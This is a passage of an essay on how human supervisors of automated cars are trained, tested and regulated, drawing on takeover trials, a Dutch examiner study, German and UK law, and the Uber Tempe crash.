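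Every failure in this trial came with a spoken request to take over, so the trial measured how people took over, not whether they could detect a failure unaided. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios couldn't test silent failures, but they recorded where people looked before the request. Compared with the basic group, those who had the lessons spent 11 percentage points more of their time looking at the road, and those who also practised spent 13 points more. The practice group also looked more at the mirrors and roadside and completed fewer of the screen tasks.

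This is encouraging, because someone who looks at the road more has a better chance of seeing a silent failure. But Level 3 drivers may not want to keep watching the road, since the system is meant to let them do something else. The practice group also received extra instruction, so longer contact with the trainers may explain part of its advantage. The test followed immediately after training, so we don't know whether people would still be glancing at their mirrors after six months of regular use.

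Experienced drivers can benefit from training too. RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020) describes a simulator study in which one group of experienced drivers learned a checklist for taking over from a Level 3 car and another read an operating manual. During the handover, 90 percent of the checklist group noticed a car following too closely, significantly more than in the group that read the manual. Looking for hazards that the alert didn't identify is closer to monitoring than braking on request is, but the alert still prompted the drivers to start looking.

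None of these trials can show how many years of driving would have the same effect as a training course. To find out, researchers would have to train half of a group of novices and half of a group of experienced drivers, then test all four groups on the same silent failures. If trained novices did as well as untrained experienced drivers, the course could substitute for experience. It would be a supplement if it helped novices and experienced drivers equally.

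### What driving assessors look for

Licensing authorities will have to define good supervision before they can test it. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight people who train driving examiners in the Netherlands. ALKS is a Level 3 feature that can drive in motorway traffic jams.

The assessors sat at a dummy steering wheel behind the real driver of a modified Renault and watched the road on a screen. A partition hid the driver, so the car seemed to drive itself. The researchers told the assessors they could take their eyes off the road while the system was on, and asked them to think aloud throughout. The researchers then used a language model to help sort the comments into themes.

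The themes were checking the surroundings immediately after a takeover request, understanding why the request had come, stepping in early to keep traffic flowing, staying engaged as a supervisor, and knowing which mode the car was in while sitting ready to take over. So the assessors generally behaved as a Level 2 driver should, although the system allowed them to stop paying attention.

A driving examiner who shares these standards might fail a candidate for reading a magazine in a traffic jam, even though Level 3 systems exist partly to let people do that. If a system needs continuous supervision to be used safely, it has been wrongly labelled Level 3, and a stricter driving test wouldn't fix that.

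The study shows what experts value, but not whether it works. The assessors used the system only briefly, knew that researchers were recording them, and described their thoughts aloud, which would have kept their minds on the traffic. They drive at least 20,000 km a year, but the study had no comparison group of less experienced drivers. The experimenters triggered takeover requests and didn't measure how well anyone detected a silent failure.

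An examiner should keep watching after the candidate takes the wheel. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an earlier road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they looked at the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. A test that timed only the first hand movement would miss most of that period.

### What the law asks of the supervisor

An ordinary driving licence shows that someone once passed a manual driving test, but not that they have driven recently or can stay attentive while a car drives itself for an hour. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that traditional training and tests don't cover skills such as understanding how the automated system performs and managing changes of control.

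Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover Level 3 automation. The person who switches on the automation is still legally the driver, even while the car steers itself, and so needs a licence. They may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must take over when the system alerts them or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended. The second duty requires them to detect some failures without an alert. It probably applies when a driver feels a tyre burst, but not when a driver who is reading fails to notice a slight drift.

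In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires less of the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The user-in-charge generally isn't liable for how the car drives itself, but must take over after a request. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, recommended that this person be qualified and fit to drive. The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. Until a car is authorised under the scheme, anyone using the car's driver assistance has the same duties as any other driver.

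Rules for people who supervise test cars or remotely help driverless cars sometimes call for more than a driving licence. The table draws on California's 2018 testing rules, Britain's 2015 code of practice for road trials, and a 2022 German ordinance on driverless vehicles.

| Person | Where | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in a test car | California | A licence held for three years, a good recent driving record, and a training course |
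| Safety driver in a test car | United Kingdom | A licence, with several years' driving experience recommended; the code is not itself law |
| Remote operator of a driverless test car | California | A licence for that class of vehicle |
| Technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle | Germany | A licence, an engineering or technician's qualification, and training |

These are the requirements as each country or state first set them out in those documents. Regulators often revise such rules, and California proposed extensive changes in 2025, so anyone planning a trial should check the current text.

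The evidence only modestly supports requiring a minimum number of years of driving. Experienced drivers anticipated trouble in traffic better than novices, which safety drivers need to do. But Uber's operators all had some driving experience, and the placebo group in Massachusetts had more than three years on average. California's additional training requirement therefore seems at least as important as its three-year minimum.

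An ordinary licence certifies some skills that don't apply to remote operation. A remote operator watching a screen can't feel the car sway or the steering pull, but can still use what they know about other road users. In Germany, a technical supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously and mainly handles situations it can't resolve, so knowledge of the system may matter more than recent driving practice.

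Wang and colleagues report that China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train ordinary users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. In the United States, the association of state motor vehicle administrators recommends adding automation to driver education. The effect will depend heavily on the kind of training. The Massachusetts trial suggests that drivers will learn very little they can use if carmakers can comply by handing over a manual.

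### Practice, staged failures and supervisor training

A regulator could require regular manual driving, just as Bainbridge suggested regular manual control for plant operators. This would be easy to check, because the car can record when its automation is off. Regular practice might limit skill loss, but no trial has tested whether an extra hour of manual driving a week makes people better at monitoring the automation. The extra hour also adds risk if the automation has fewer crashes than the driver. A company that tests cars would also have to pay for hours in which it isn't testing its automation.

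There is better evidence for staged failures. Rossi and colleagues had a simulated automated car fail to stop at traffic lights, and found that drivers' reaction times differed significantly between the first failure and later ones. They also report that in Young and Stanton's braking experiment, experienced drivers responded faster to a second kind of failure than to the first. That experiment included both unexpected and expected failures, so these drivers may have been faster because they were expecting a failure.

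The main weakness of staged failures as training is that their effect may fade. A person who has just seen the car run two red lights will watch closely at the third, but may be less attentive after a month in which the car has stopped at every light. Repeating the exercise every few weeks might maintain the effect. Doing this in a simulator takes money and time, and nobody should deliberately make a car fail silently in public traffic. A slide show like the one in Massachusetts costs almost nothing to distribute, but it only teaches people to recognise visible limits.

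A separate qualification for supervisors would test the work they do. Unlike an ordinary driving test, it could include an hour of uneventful monitoring followed by a silent failure. But an examiner would get only one or two useful observations from each candidate, so luck would play a large part in the result. Candidates would also behave more carefully during the test than they would at work. The operator in Tempe had passed a written test and a driving test, and had received an award for her work.

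The burden of a qualification depends on who needs it. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks and had 254 of them in Tempe. A state can reasonably require that much training from a test company, but hardly from everyone who buys a car with lane keeping. Systems also differ between manufacturers and change with software updates, so a buyer's certificate might soon be out of date.

### Would better design do more?

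Some would say this effort is misdirected, because people are poor monitors and engineers can change the car more easily than its driver. The Tempe crash gives this objection a good deal of support. Uber's converted Volvo came with collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's automation was on, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path. With no response from the driver, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within about a second could have stopped in time. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done less well. But in closed-course tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard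 car also stopped or slowed sharply.

A car can't warn its driver about a failure that none of its systems has detected. Here the benefit came from a second system that didn't depend on the first. Better alerts from Uber's own automation would have helped less, because it didn't detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before it happened.

Uber also changed how it supervised its test operators. Five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one, and afterwards it went back to two. It added a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a manager when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It also lowered the maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25. In the simulator study *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, speed affected every measure of how well people took over, but the results did not support excluding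 drivers by age.

AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* reported that the NTSB recommended that states require companies to plan for inattentive operators before testing on public roads. The NTSB cannot impose this requirement itself. I think such a plan would improve safety more than raising the minimum driving experience from, say, one year to three. An attention camera addresses distraction, which was the Tempe operator's problem, and it can do so on every trip, whereas a licence is checked once.

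Cameras can confirm that a driver is looking at the road, but not that the driver understands what is happening there. Automatic braking won't correct a steering fault. As these systems improve, a supervisor will need to act less often.

People wouldn't have to detect failures in a car that needed no supervisor. Level 4 vehicles already drive without a supervisor on some routes, but a private buyer can't yet rely on one for every journey. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems because of cost, low demand and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. For now, most people with an automated car will supervise it at Level 2, with a licence they earned by driving manually.
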